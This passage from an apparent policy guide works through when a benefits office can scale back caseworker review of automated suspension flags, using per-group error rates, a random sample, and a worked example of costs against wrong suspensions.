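7. After about three months, put the measured rates into the formula, separately for each group of flags. Reduce review only for groups in which it costs more than the harm it prevents, and keep reading a random tenth of them. Return to full review if the override count or the log sample sets off an alarm, or if a re-approval trigger occurs.

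Suppose the Household Benefits Office has corrected the four-weekly rule and now gets 370 flags a week, ten of them wrong. That is 2.7 per cent, just below the 3 per cent needed to make review worthwhile if a wrong suspension costs £1,000. But the average combines two different groups. Say 90 of the flags are for claimants who sent payslips, and seven of those are wrong, or 8 per cent. Of the 280 flags for claimants who didn't, three are wrong, or 1 per cent.

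The office could therefore read all 90 files with payslips and a random 28 of the others, which would take about 30 hours a week instead of 93. If caseworkers catch 60 per cent of the wrong flags in both groups, wrong suspensions would rise from four a week to between five and six. The extra wrong suspensions would all be of claimants who hadn't sent payslips.

Once the 63 hours and the missed overpayments are counted, the reduction makes sense only if the office puts the cost of a wrong suspension at less than about £2,700. The official who approves the change should sign off on that figure as well as the hours saved.
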